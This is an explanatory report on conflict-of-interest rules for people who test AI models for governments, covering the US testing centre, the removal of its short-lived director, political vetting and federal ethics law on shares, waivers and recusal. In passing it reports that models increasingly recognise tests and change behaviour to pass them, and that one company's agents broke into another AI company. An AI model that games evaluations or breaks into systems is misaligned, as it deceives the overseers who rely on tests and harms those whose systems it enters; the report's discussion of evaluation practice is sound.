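# Conflict-of-interest rules for people who evaluate AI models: government screening of staff with ties to AI companies

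## Who tests AI models for governments, and what ties they have

Several governments now test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, and whether they behave as their makers intend. Testers need a close understanding of how these models work, and most people with that knowledge work or have worked for the companies that build them. Officials therefore use conflict-of-interest rules to decide whether a person with links to an AI company may test models for a government, which models they may test, and on what conditions.

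People disagree about what the rules should be. Some would let the political leadership choose the testers. Others would bar anyone with ties to AI companies, while others would allow such people under certain conditions. Still others would have companies' own staff test their competitors' models.

### What a tester decides

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically put a series of questions or scenarios to the model and analyse its responses. Testers make choices throughout this process, so who does the testing matters more than it would for an exam with fixed questions and a fixed answer key.

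Someone has to choose the tasks used to test an AI model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. A different set might have ranked the two models differently.

The next step is elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that many capabilities were not deliberately built and may stay hidden until a tester finds the right prompts, connects the right tools or uses more computing power. Suppose a tester sets a model twenty hacking tasks and it solves six. Another week of work on the prompts and tools might raise the score to fourteen or leave it at six, and nobody knows which until someone does that work. A tester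 who stops at six can report that score truthfully, but outsiders can't tell whether it reflects a weak model or a weak effort by the tester.

The think tank IFP points out that evaluators must also comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a task by brute force, or failed only because the question had a flaw. The final answer alone can mislead. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies tests of AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a huge mistake on the way. NPR reports that evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. So when a model declines to do something dangerous during a test, the tester has to judge whether it would also decline in ordinary use.

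Finally, someone writes the report and chooses how to describe the results. If a model solved six of twenty tasks, the writer can give that figure, say that the model "showed limited ability", or say that it "already solves nearly a third of the tasks". Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what such reports include or leave out.

Errors that overstate a model's abilities are easier to catch than errors that understate them. A sceptic can ask for the transcripts if a tester claims that the model solved fourteen tasks, but a tester who stops early leaves no transcripts of the work not done. An evaluation can therefore be lenient purely because of what the tester left out, which makes bias hard to catch by checking finished reports.

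It is also hard to limit testers with company ties to parts of the job where those ties do no harm. Thurnherr and colleagues note that the line between developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation can be blurry, because reading the results correctly may require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. If an official bars such a tester from running the test but lets her design the tasks, she still has much of her influence over the outcome.

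### The government bodies

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most writing about it still uses the name CAISI.

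The centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers (companies that build AI models) and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the centre early access to new models, reportedly with safeguards reduced or disabled, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*.

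No statute sets out the centre's role, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By mid-September neither that bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The centre also lacks a permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

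CAISI is also short of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some counts reach $15 million because they include one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and the House bill would authorise $20 million a year. So far Congress has passed only a stopgap, which holds federal agencies at current funding levels through 11 December, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. CAISI's funding is presumably unchanged as a result.

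Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, if the personal website veda.ng has the figure right. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it is much bigger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer's starts from a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press's from $10 million. Both imply a British budget of $80–90 million a year.

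Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to carry out inspections and impose fines, according to veda.ng. A biased evaluation there could contribute to a penalty, while one at CAISI or UK AISI would contribute to advice, though governments and developers may well act on that advice.

Private organisations do much of the remaining work. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests models and is outside both the developer and the government. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a prominent example. An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator that works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Anthropic was the first to announce such an arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026.

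### Ties and their direction

A tie is any link between an evaluator and a developer. A conflict of interest exists when a tie could sway the evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does.

The most obvious tie is a current job. CAISI invites experts to join as guest researchers as well as federal employees, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. A guest may well have an employer elsewhere. Past jobs are far more common. Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. AISI, the British institute, wants expertise and advertises on its website that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

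Testers can still hold shares in an AI company after leaving it, and the value of those shares depends on how well the company does. Discussing a future job with a company creates a tie before any money changes hands. Funding creates ties for whole organisations. NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to keep relations with companies cordial, because it works with their nonpublic models and uses their products for free, though it says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees. Testers can also have ties through family and friends. A disclosure form will capture a spouse's job at a developer if it has a question about it, but it usually won't capture friendships, and in a field this small many testers will have friends at the companies whose models they test.

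How a tie to an AI company might affect an evaluation depends on whose model is being tested. Here, "evaluated developer" means the company that built the model, and "rival developers" means its competitors.

A tie to the developer being evaluated may make a tester lenient. In a hypothetical case, Anna works for a government institute and owns shares in the company whose model she is testing. The model solves six of the twenty hacking tasks. She would have spent another week working on the prompts if the model had come from any other company, but she reports the six without doing that extra work.

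A tie to a rival developer may make a tester harsh. Ben, also invented, left a developer to work for the government and hopes to go back. He tests a competitor's model and gets three ambiguous results. He counts all three as dangerous successes, and the competitor postpones its launch by a month.

A developer that lends staff to the government may also gain access to a rival's secrets. Suppose Clara, on loan from one developer, tests another's unreleased model fairly. After weeks of testing, she knows where the model is strong, and the next month she returns to her old job. A second tester checking her conclusions would find nothing wrong with them, but that check would not stop her from taking what she learned back to her employer.

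These are tendencies, and a past job in particular can bias an evaluator for or against a former employer. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before she founded METR, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and by her own account she had been among OpenAI's most openly critical employees. There is little reason to assume she would go easy on the company, which might instead worry that she would be too harsh.

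Ties to rivals of the evaluated developer can also be more common than ties to the developer itself. Suppose a centre tests one model from each of five developers, and a tester holds shares in one of those companies. She has a tie to the evaluated developer in one evaluation and to a rival in the other four. Her conflict of interest in those four is probably weaker, since a setback for one competitor helps her company only a little, but a rule that only bars her from testing her own company's model doesn't address it.

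### Three checks that share a name

Talk of "screening" evaluators often runs together three checks that have little to do with one another.

In ethics screening, ethics officials check a person's ties against conflict-of-interest rules. Under a NIST notice for an evaluator's job at CAISI, for example, the person hired must file a confidential financial disclosure, Form OGE-450, within 30 days of starting work and then every year.

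Security vetting checks whether a person can be trusted with secret information. NIST handles it separately from conflicts of interest when dealing with outside researchers. It requires them to disclose potential conflicts, and it also puts foreign nationals through a security review and a background check, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. A tester with a spotless record and a large holding of AI shares could pass the security check and still have a conflict of interest.

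Political vetting checks whether a person is acceptable to the political leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.

Past employment, such as three years at Anthropic, can matter to all three checks. An ethics official will ask whether it could sway the person's judgement, and may solve the problem by keeping that person off Anthropic's models. A security officer will ask whether the person might leak information. If the leadership objects because it dislikes Anthropic, that restriction does not resolve the objection.

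### Remedies, and what they are for

Where a tie does create a conflict, officials can choose among five main remedies. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Disclosure. The tester reports the tie and carries on with the work.
2. Recusal. The tester stays out of a particular matter because of the tie, but keeps the job.
3. Divestiture. The tester sells or gives up a financial interest in order to remove the conflict.
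4. A cooling-off period. For a fixed time after leaving a company or an office, the person may not do certain work.
5. Exclusion. The person may not do evaluation work at all.

An official can also grant a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite a conflict.

The order is rough, and a stronger remedy is not always a better fit. Divestiture deals with Anna's shares but would not deal with a friendship. Ben was testing a competitor's models, so recusal from his old employer's models would not have stopped him. Clara's case calls for a restriction on what she does after she leaves the government. The burden of a remedy also varies. A large institute can have a colleague take over when someone steps aside, but a small centre that already struggles to recruit may have no one else to do the work.

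All five remedies act on ties rather than directly on bias, because people can look up a tie. Actual bias, meaning that the tie changed a judgement, is very hard to establish from outside, and the tester may not notice it herself. A person whose forms list no ties may still be biased by friendship, a grudge or conviction.

The appearance of bias is a separate problem. It arises when an outsider who knows about the tie could reasonably doubt the result, however fair the tester was. If Anna had put in the extra week and the model had still solved only six tasks, her finding would be correct. But the company's competitors would understandably not believe it once they learned about her shares. Even though nobody did anything wrong, this would hurt a government that needs others to act on its evaluations.

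When an evaluation is published, outsiders can check the work instead of guessing at the testers' motives. But in June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped. The centre's page still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June. When an evaluation of an American model is unpublished, outsiders have little to go on except what they know about the testers.

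## The removal of Collin Burns and vetting by political leadership

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run CAISI. The Trump administration had by then been fighting openly with Anthropic for about two months, and Burns was removed within days. His case is the clearest public example of a government rejecting someone for a model evaluation job because the political leadership would not accept him.

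### The quarrel with Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad in 2025. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI regulation through Democratic states. Anthropic had opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and had backed a California law that makes large developers publish their safety protocols.

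The break came when Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. According to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), this was unprecedented for a Silicon Valley company. Within hours, OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had turned down. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, accused Anthropic's chief executive of having a "God complex". Lazarus (2026) called Michael the Pentagon's most aggressive public combatant in the dispute.

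The government still needed Anthropic's models. By April the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its strong hacking abilities. So Burns was to lead the testing of models from a company that one part of the government had blacklisted and another relied on.

### Four days in April

On 24 April the Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that Burns had started work on Monday and that the White House had pushed him out on Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the main passages. Two people told the Post that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. One of them said some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection beforehand.

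The Commerce Department gave a different account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, the department had selected another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, but gave no reason. An earlier version of the article had said that Burns would leave CAISI, which fits better with his having already started there.

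These accounts conflict less than they seem, because a new federal employee can start work before his paperwork is finished. They do differ on who made the decision and why, though Commerce said nothing about the reason that contradicts the Post's sources. A June Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also said that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign and that some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic. A second newsroom therefore reported the same story, but it also relied on unnamed people, who may have been the same ones.

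Burns's past at Anthropic was very likely at least part of the reason for his removal, but how large a part is harder to say. If the White House was mainly angry that nobody had told it, officials could notify it before the next appointment, and a former Anthropic employee might still get the job. If it objected to Anthropic itself, notifying it would not have helped.

Almost everything publicly known about Burns's finances comes from a social-media post by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Ball wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and he called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". Ball was sympathetic to Burns and was not an ethics official. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reported that Ball took a job at OpenAI in June. Ball did not specify whether Burns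 sold shares he owned or gave up shares he had not yet earned, or whether Burns had any left.

No recusal plan or ethics review for Burns has become public. Federal ethics rules would ordinarily have kept him off matters involving Anthropic for about a year unless an official gave permission, but it is unknown whether anyone at Commerce had worked out how that would operate. Departments rarely discuss personnel decisions, so a review may still have taken place. Nobody has publicly claimed that Burns had a conflict of interest that the usual remedies could not handle.

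### Who has run the centre since

Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had spent his career in government and academia. He resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July but gave no reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary, though in April the department had announced him simply as the next director.

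Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. There was still no permanent director in November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Political vetting doesn't fully explain this turnover. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute also lacked a permanent head in February 2025, more than a year before anyone had picked Burns. But vetting did not bring stability. Fall, the administration's own choice, was gone by the end of July.

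Control of the centre meanwhile moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report in The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around the time of Burns's removal. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Journal reported that by June, Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. White House officials also had the centre take down its announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

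In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination with Commerce had been a problem and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions. The informal reporting lines that two former officials described to AP in November are probably the same arrangement or grew out of it. The centre is still formally part of Commerce.

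### Why a government might insist on choosing

One argument for political vetting is that voters will hold the president responsible if CAISI wrongly judges a model safe and someone uses it to shut down a hospital network. Few of those voters will have heard of the ethics office at NIST. It is reasonable for the person who answers for a decision to want a say in who makes it, and presidents choose the heads of many agencies on this basis. The director of a testing centre also has duties beyond testing, such as deciding which models come first, negotiating with companies for access, and telling ministers and generals what to worry about.

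The centre's usefulness also depends on trust, because its findings matter only when other officials choose to act on them. If Burns had told the Pentagon in May that an Anthropic model was safe, Hegseth would probably have dismissed the finding, however honest Burns was. Someone could therefore consider Burns entirely fair-minded and still think he was the wrong director for this administration.

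National security strengthens the argument. Governments routinely deny people access to secrets based on doubt rather than proof that they would leak, because one mistake can do so much damage. More of the government's model testing now falls under national security. In June Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and gave the NSA's director the power to decide when to share the results with developers, as Senator Budd's office described in its letter.

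This side's best example came that same month, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their hacking abilities. Amazon had raised concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards. CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, Anthropic made more, and the models came back on 1 July, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If Burns had still been director, he would have left Anthropic at most a few months earlier. Stepping aside would have left the centre without its head for perhaps its most important decision of the year. If he had taken part and sided with Anthropic, few people in the administration would have believed him.

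This argument applies much better to a director than to the staff. The person who runs the hacking tasks does not negotiate with companies or brief the cabinet. A government can hold her to account by having someone else repeat her tests, even if it dislikes her former employer. The White House would need a different argument to extend the treatment of Burns to every tester, and nobody in the administration has publicly made one.

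### The objection to effective altruists

Some officials object to what evaluators believe as well as to where they have worked. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that by mid-September 2026 leading figures in the administration were attacking effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some of the movement's wealthiest supporters give heavily to work on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe.

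Sacks had made the case in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective-altruist billionaires, according to Roytburg (2025). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage.

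The charge is roughly that donors who fear AI pay for research groups, and people from those groups take government jobs, where they produce alarming findings that lead to regulation. The regulation would burden small companies more than a large one such as Anthropic, in which some people close to the movement have invested. On this view, an evaluator who owns no shares in a company can still serve its interests, and a financial disclosure form won't show it.

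Its supporters can point to some documents. Three days before Burns started work, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House, had used a little-known law to bring in staff. Matheny and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. That fairly describes the funding, although people can also support the same policy as a company because they think it is good.

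Private evaluators face the same complaint. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their closeness to effective altruism and to the companies they examine. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the American institute in 2024 and recently took a seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit.

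The marriage deserves attention because a spouse on the board of a developer's foundation is a family tie, whatever the couple believe about effective altruism. Combining the tie with a complaint about philosophy makes it harder to deal with, because the remedy for a tie, such as keeping the investigator off OpenAI cases, does nothing about a belief.

The objectors are right that a tester's beliefs can bias her. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may read an unclear result as a dangerous one. But the opposite belief can bias her too. Sacks and other advisers warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation, according to the Hindustan Times text of the Journal's June report. A tester who agreed with them would have a reason to stop testing once a model had solved six tasks out of twenty. If a government screens out only the people who expect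 a catastrophe, the remaining testers will lean towards finding no danger.

Worry about AI is also no longer a reliable sign that someone belongs to a particular movement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could wreak havoc on the banking system, according to another Journal report, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration say the attacks on effective altruism distract from growing public concern about AI.

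### Loyalty is not the same as having no conflict

A loyalty test can miss a real conflict of interest, since a loyal appointee may own a large stake in AI companies. It can also exclude someone whose conflict could have been managed. Officials might have managed Burns's by having him recuse himself and sell any remaining shares.

Political vetting can also exclude one company's former staff while sparing those of other companies. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the concern the Post's sources described was about Anthropic. A centre might have ten testers from industry, five who used to work at Anthropic and five who used to work at OpenAI, all slightly biased towards their old employer. If the White House removed the five from Anthropic, the only industry veterans left to test either company's models would be from OpenAI, which would help OpenAI in both cases. Keeping all ten would at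 least let their biases partly cancel out, and excluding all ten would remove those biases.

Not all ten would lean that way in practice, so the effect might be smaller or even reversed. But a White House trying to reduce bias would have no reason to start with former employees of a company it was already fighting.

The testers who stay have seen a director removed after four days, reportedly because of where he used to work. Even without an order, they may infer that the White House would not welcome a favourable report on an Anthropic model. The pressure could equally favour companies that the White House likes, and critics told AP they were worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the tech industry.

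No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a CAISI result for political reasons. The closest precedent is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2020 the first Trump administration placed two political operatives with no public health background there to try to control what the agency released about the coronavirus, according to AP's *White House puts political operatives at CDC to try to control info*. Leaked emails had already shown that the White House shelved the agency's detailed advice on reopening communities. It was unclear at the time how much the two appointees affected the agency's work. The episode is good evidence that political leaders will hold back inconvenient work, but weaker evidence that they will get scientists to reach different conclusions.

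Withholding assessments is already harmful in CAISI's case. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, recounts that during the June dispute Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official quoted by Axios said that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both statements could be true if they refer to different weeks or different safeguards. A published assessment would settle the question, but there isn't one. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supports the administration's security aims, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish, so wanting such assessments is not a partisan position.

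Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects to the whole security argument. He told AP that the administration was pushing aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He has a point about scope, since secrecy makes much more sense for a test that shows how to break into a power grid than for a test of whether a shopping agent buys the right product.

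### Officials with ties to other companies

If a past at Anthropic disqualified Burns, one would expect the administration to be at least as strict with officials who had money in AI companies, such as Sacks. The Office of Government Ethics required his venture firm to sell some but not all of its AI holdings, according to the Hindustan Times text of the Journal's report, and the firm's portfolio includes SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some of his colleagues were uneasy enough to look privately into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he left the czar's job in March, when his permitted 130 days ran out, and became co-chair of a White House advisory council whose members include Meta's chief executive. In May he persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order that would have put AI models through an extended government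 review.

Michael is a closer comparison because he led the public fight against Anthropic. He had valued his shares in xAI, a rival developer, at between $500,000 and $1 million, according to Raw Story's *Trump official in legal hot water after murky $24 million stock sale*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. He sold them on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million, according to his ethics filings, cited in IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* His profit was therefore between $4 million and about $24 million. When he took office, he also held stock in Perplexity, another Anthropic rival, according to Gizmodo. In October, Trump made him one of the leaders of the new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

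The Pentagon says that Michael has complied fully with ethics law. He had also sold the xAI shares seven weeks before Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, which counts slightly in his favor.

Defenders of the administration can also reply that Sacks and Michael were making policy, while Burns would have overseen the tests themselves. That is true, but Sacks's call to Trump in May probably affected how thoroughly the government tests models more than any single evaluation could. Defenders can reasonably add that both men went through the ethics process, with disclosure and, in Sacks's case, partial divestiture, but this raises the question of why the same process would not have been enough for Burns.

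The most consistent reply is that Trump knew and trusted these men and did not trust Burns. Anyone who believes that elected leaders should choose their evaluators can accept this, because that belief does not depend on whether an evaluator has ties to AI companies. But if trust was the reason, the removal of Burns did not protect the centre against conflicts of interest, and it sets no useful precedent for conflict-of-interest rules.

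It also matters who chooses the head of CAISI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*, technology companies and their executives have given more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with him. OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million of that in 2025. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, who agree on very little, both told the paper that the administration is too close to the industry. Conflict-of-interest rules would keep an ethics official from ruling on a tester's case if one of the companies concerned had paid him, but no such rule stops a president from choosing the head of CAISI after the companies it tests have helped pay for his campaign.

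## How US federal ethics rules decide who may work on an evaluation

Someone who tests models for CAISI works under the same ethics rules as a federal employee who tests jet engines. Congress put the strictest of these rules into criminal law. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics across the executive branch, wrote the others as regulations and last revised them broadly in *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2024). Officials in each department apply the rules to individuals.

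Suppose an engineer called Dana leaves developer A but keeps $2 million of its shares, which do not trade on a stock exchange. Three months later she joins CAISI as a regular employee. Her manager is considering her for three jobs: testing A's new model, testing a model from rival developer B, and designing a general method for measuring how well models hack. An ethics official would start with her shares, because a mistake about them can be a crime.

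### Shares and the criminal law

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, usually called section 208, makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that she knows will affect her financial interests. Giving advice counts as taking part, so a tester can break the law even if her boss makes the final decision. The interests of her spouse and minor children count as her own. So do those of any organisation that employs her, even a nonprofit that pays her nothing, and of any organisation she is negotiating with about a job, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024).

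A particular matter is work that focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. Testing one company's model is almost certainly a particular matter. Designing a test method probably is too if the test will only ever apply to the half-dozen companies that build the most advanced models, but probably isn't if anyone who makes or uses software might adopt the method.

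The work must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. That means a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, although the amount does not matter. AI testing does not clearly meet this definition, because companies may ignore CAISI's findings. Dana could therefore argue that her test would not directly affect the value of A's shares. That argument became weaker in June 2026, when Anthropic's new models were under export controls and CAISI judged the company's first fix for them inadequate. An official who remembers that episode would very likely keep Dana off A's model while she owns the shares.

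B's model is a harder case. If Dana finds the model dangerous and B delays its release, A may gain customers, and section 208 covers effects on competitors. One example in the regulations concerns an adviser to the Food and Drug Administration who reviews a new lung cancer drug while owning shares in the company that makes the only similar drug. Approving the new drug would clearly reduce that company's sales. But B has several competitors, so a month's delay might bring A few customers. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether Dana may test B's model.

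The general method would affect A only as one of several companies. That can still create a conflict of interest when the class of companies is narrow. The official would therefore want to know which companies the test will cover and whether A's models are likely to do unusually well or badly on it.

A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five if wilful. Prosecutions are rare. As of about August, TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal enforcement records, had listed two prosecutions under section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code for fiscal 2026. The law presumably works mostly by leading people to ask an ethics official first and then stay out of the matter.

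### Small holdings, sales and waivers

The Office of Government Ethics exempts small holdings, but only of publicly traded shares. *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 for companies that are parties to a matter, such as a company whose model CAISI is testing. It also created an exemption, with a limit of $25,000, for companies that are not parties but would be affected, such as rivals. The drug adviser, who owned $20,000 in shares, could therefore take part. For matters that affect a whole class of companies, an employee may own up to $25,000 in any one of them and $50,000 in all of them together. Each limit includes shares owned by the employee's spouse and minor children.

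This allowance does not cover unlisted shares, so a tester with $500 in an unlisted company cannot test its model, even though $14,000 in a listed company would be allowed. This is presumably because anyone can look up the price of a listed share, and its owner can usually sell it within minutes.

The two best-known AI companies now fall on different sides of this distinction. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still unlisted and has postponed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, the $15,000 limit would cover 134 shares, whereas a tester with even one OpenAI share gets no exemption.

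Shares in a parent company can also create a conflict, because the Office of Government Ethics generally treats a matter that affects a subsidiary as one that affects its parent. A tester with $20,000 in Alphabet stock would therefore have a conflict over Google DeepMind's models. She might also have one over Anthropic's models, since Google's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $100 billion, but this is less clear because Anthropic is not a Google subsidiary. An ordinary index fund does not create a conflict, because diversified funds are exempt whatever they hold.

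Dana's $2 million holding is far too large for any exemption, so the obvious remedy is to sell it. That can be hard because private companies often restrict who may buy their shares and when. Selling can remain difficult just after a company lists. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell, possibly until mid-May 2027, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An engineer who moved from Anthropic to CAISI this month might therefore be unable to sell most of a large holding of listed shares until spring.

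Tax is another obstacle. If Dana's shares were almost worthless when she got them, she would owe more than $400,000 in federal tax when she sold them. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that lets her defer the tax. She must get the certificate before the sale and move the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale.

Selling the shares may not remove every financial interest. If A still owes Dana a bonus that depends on its profits, section 208 bars her from working on matters that affect A until A fixes the amount. A bonus of a fixed amount usually doesn't disqualify her, unless her work could affect A's ability or willingness to pay it.

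If she cannot sell, the official who appointed her can grant a waiver. The official must find in writing, after considering factors such as the size of her interest, her total wealth and her role, that the interest is not large enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The waiver must be issued before she starts the work, because a later one does not excuse what she has already done, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Guidance on Waivers under 18 U.S.C. § 208(b)* (2010). The office's *Consultation and notification regarding waivers* also requires the official to consult it beforehand when practicable and to send it a copy of the waiver.

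A waiver for Dana to test A's model would be hard to defend, because $2 million is probably most of what she owns. A waiver would be easier to justify for a billionaire, since the same sum might be a small part of his wealth. David Sacks, the former AI czar, worked under waivers for his cryptocurrency and AI interests in 2025. Comparing an interest with a person's wealth makes some sense, since $2 million would tempt most engineers more than a billionaire. But this comparison also makes it easier for rich people than for ordinary employees to keep large holdings in the companies their work affects.

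### Former employers and spouses

Suppose Dana sells everything and A owes her nothing. Section 208 no longer applies to her, so the official turns to the Office of Government Ethics' impartiality regulation, *Personal and business relationships* (2025). Under it, an employee has a "covered relationship" with any organisation she worked for within the last year, with members of her household, with close relatives, and with any organisation that employs her spouse, parent or child.

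If a federal employee has a covered relationship with a party to a matter, she must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. If so, she should stay out of the matter unless an official authorises her to take part. Her reputation for honesty is irrelevant because the test concerns appearances.

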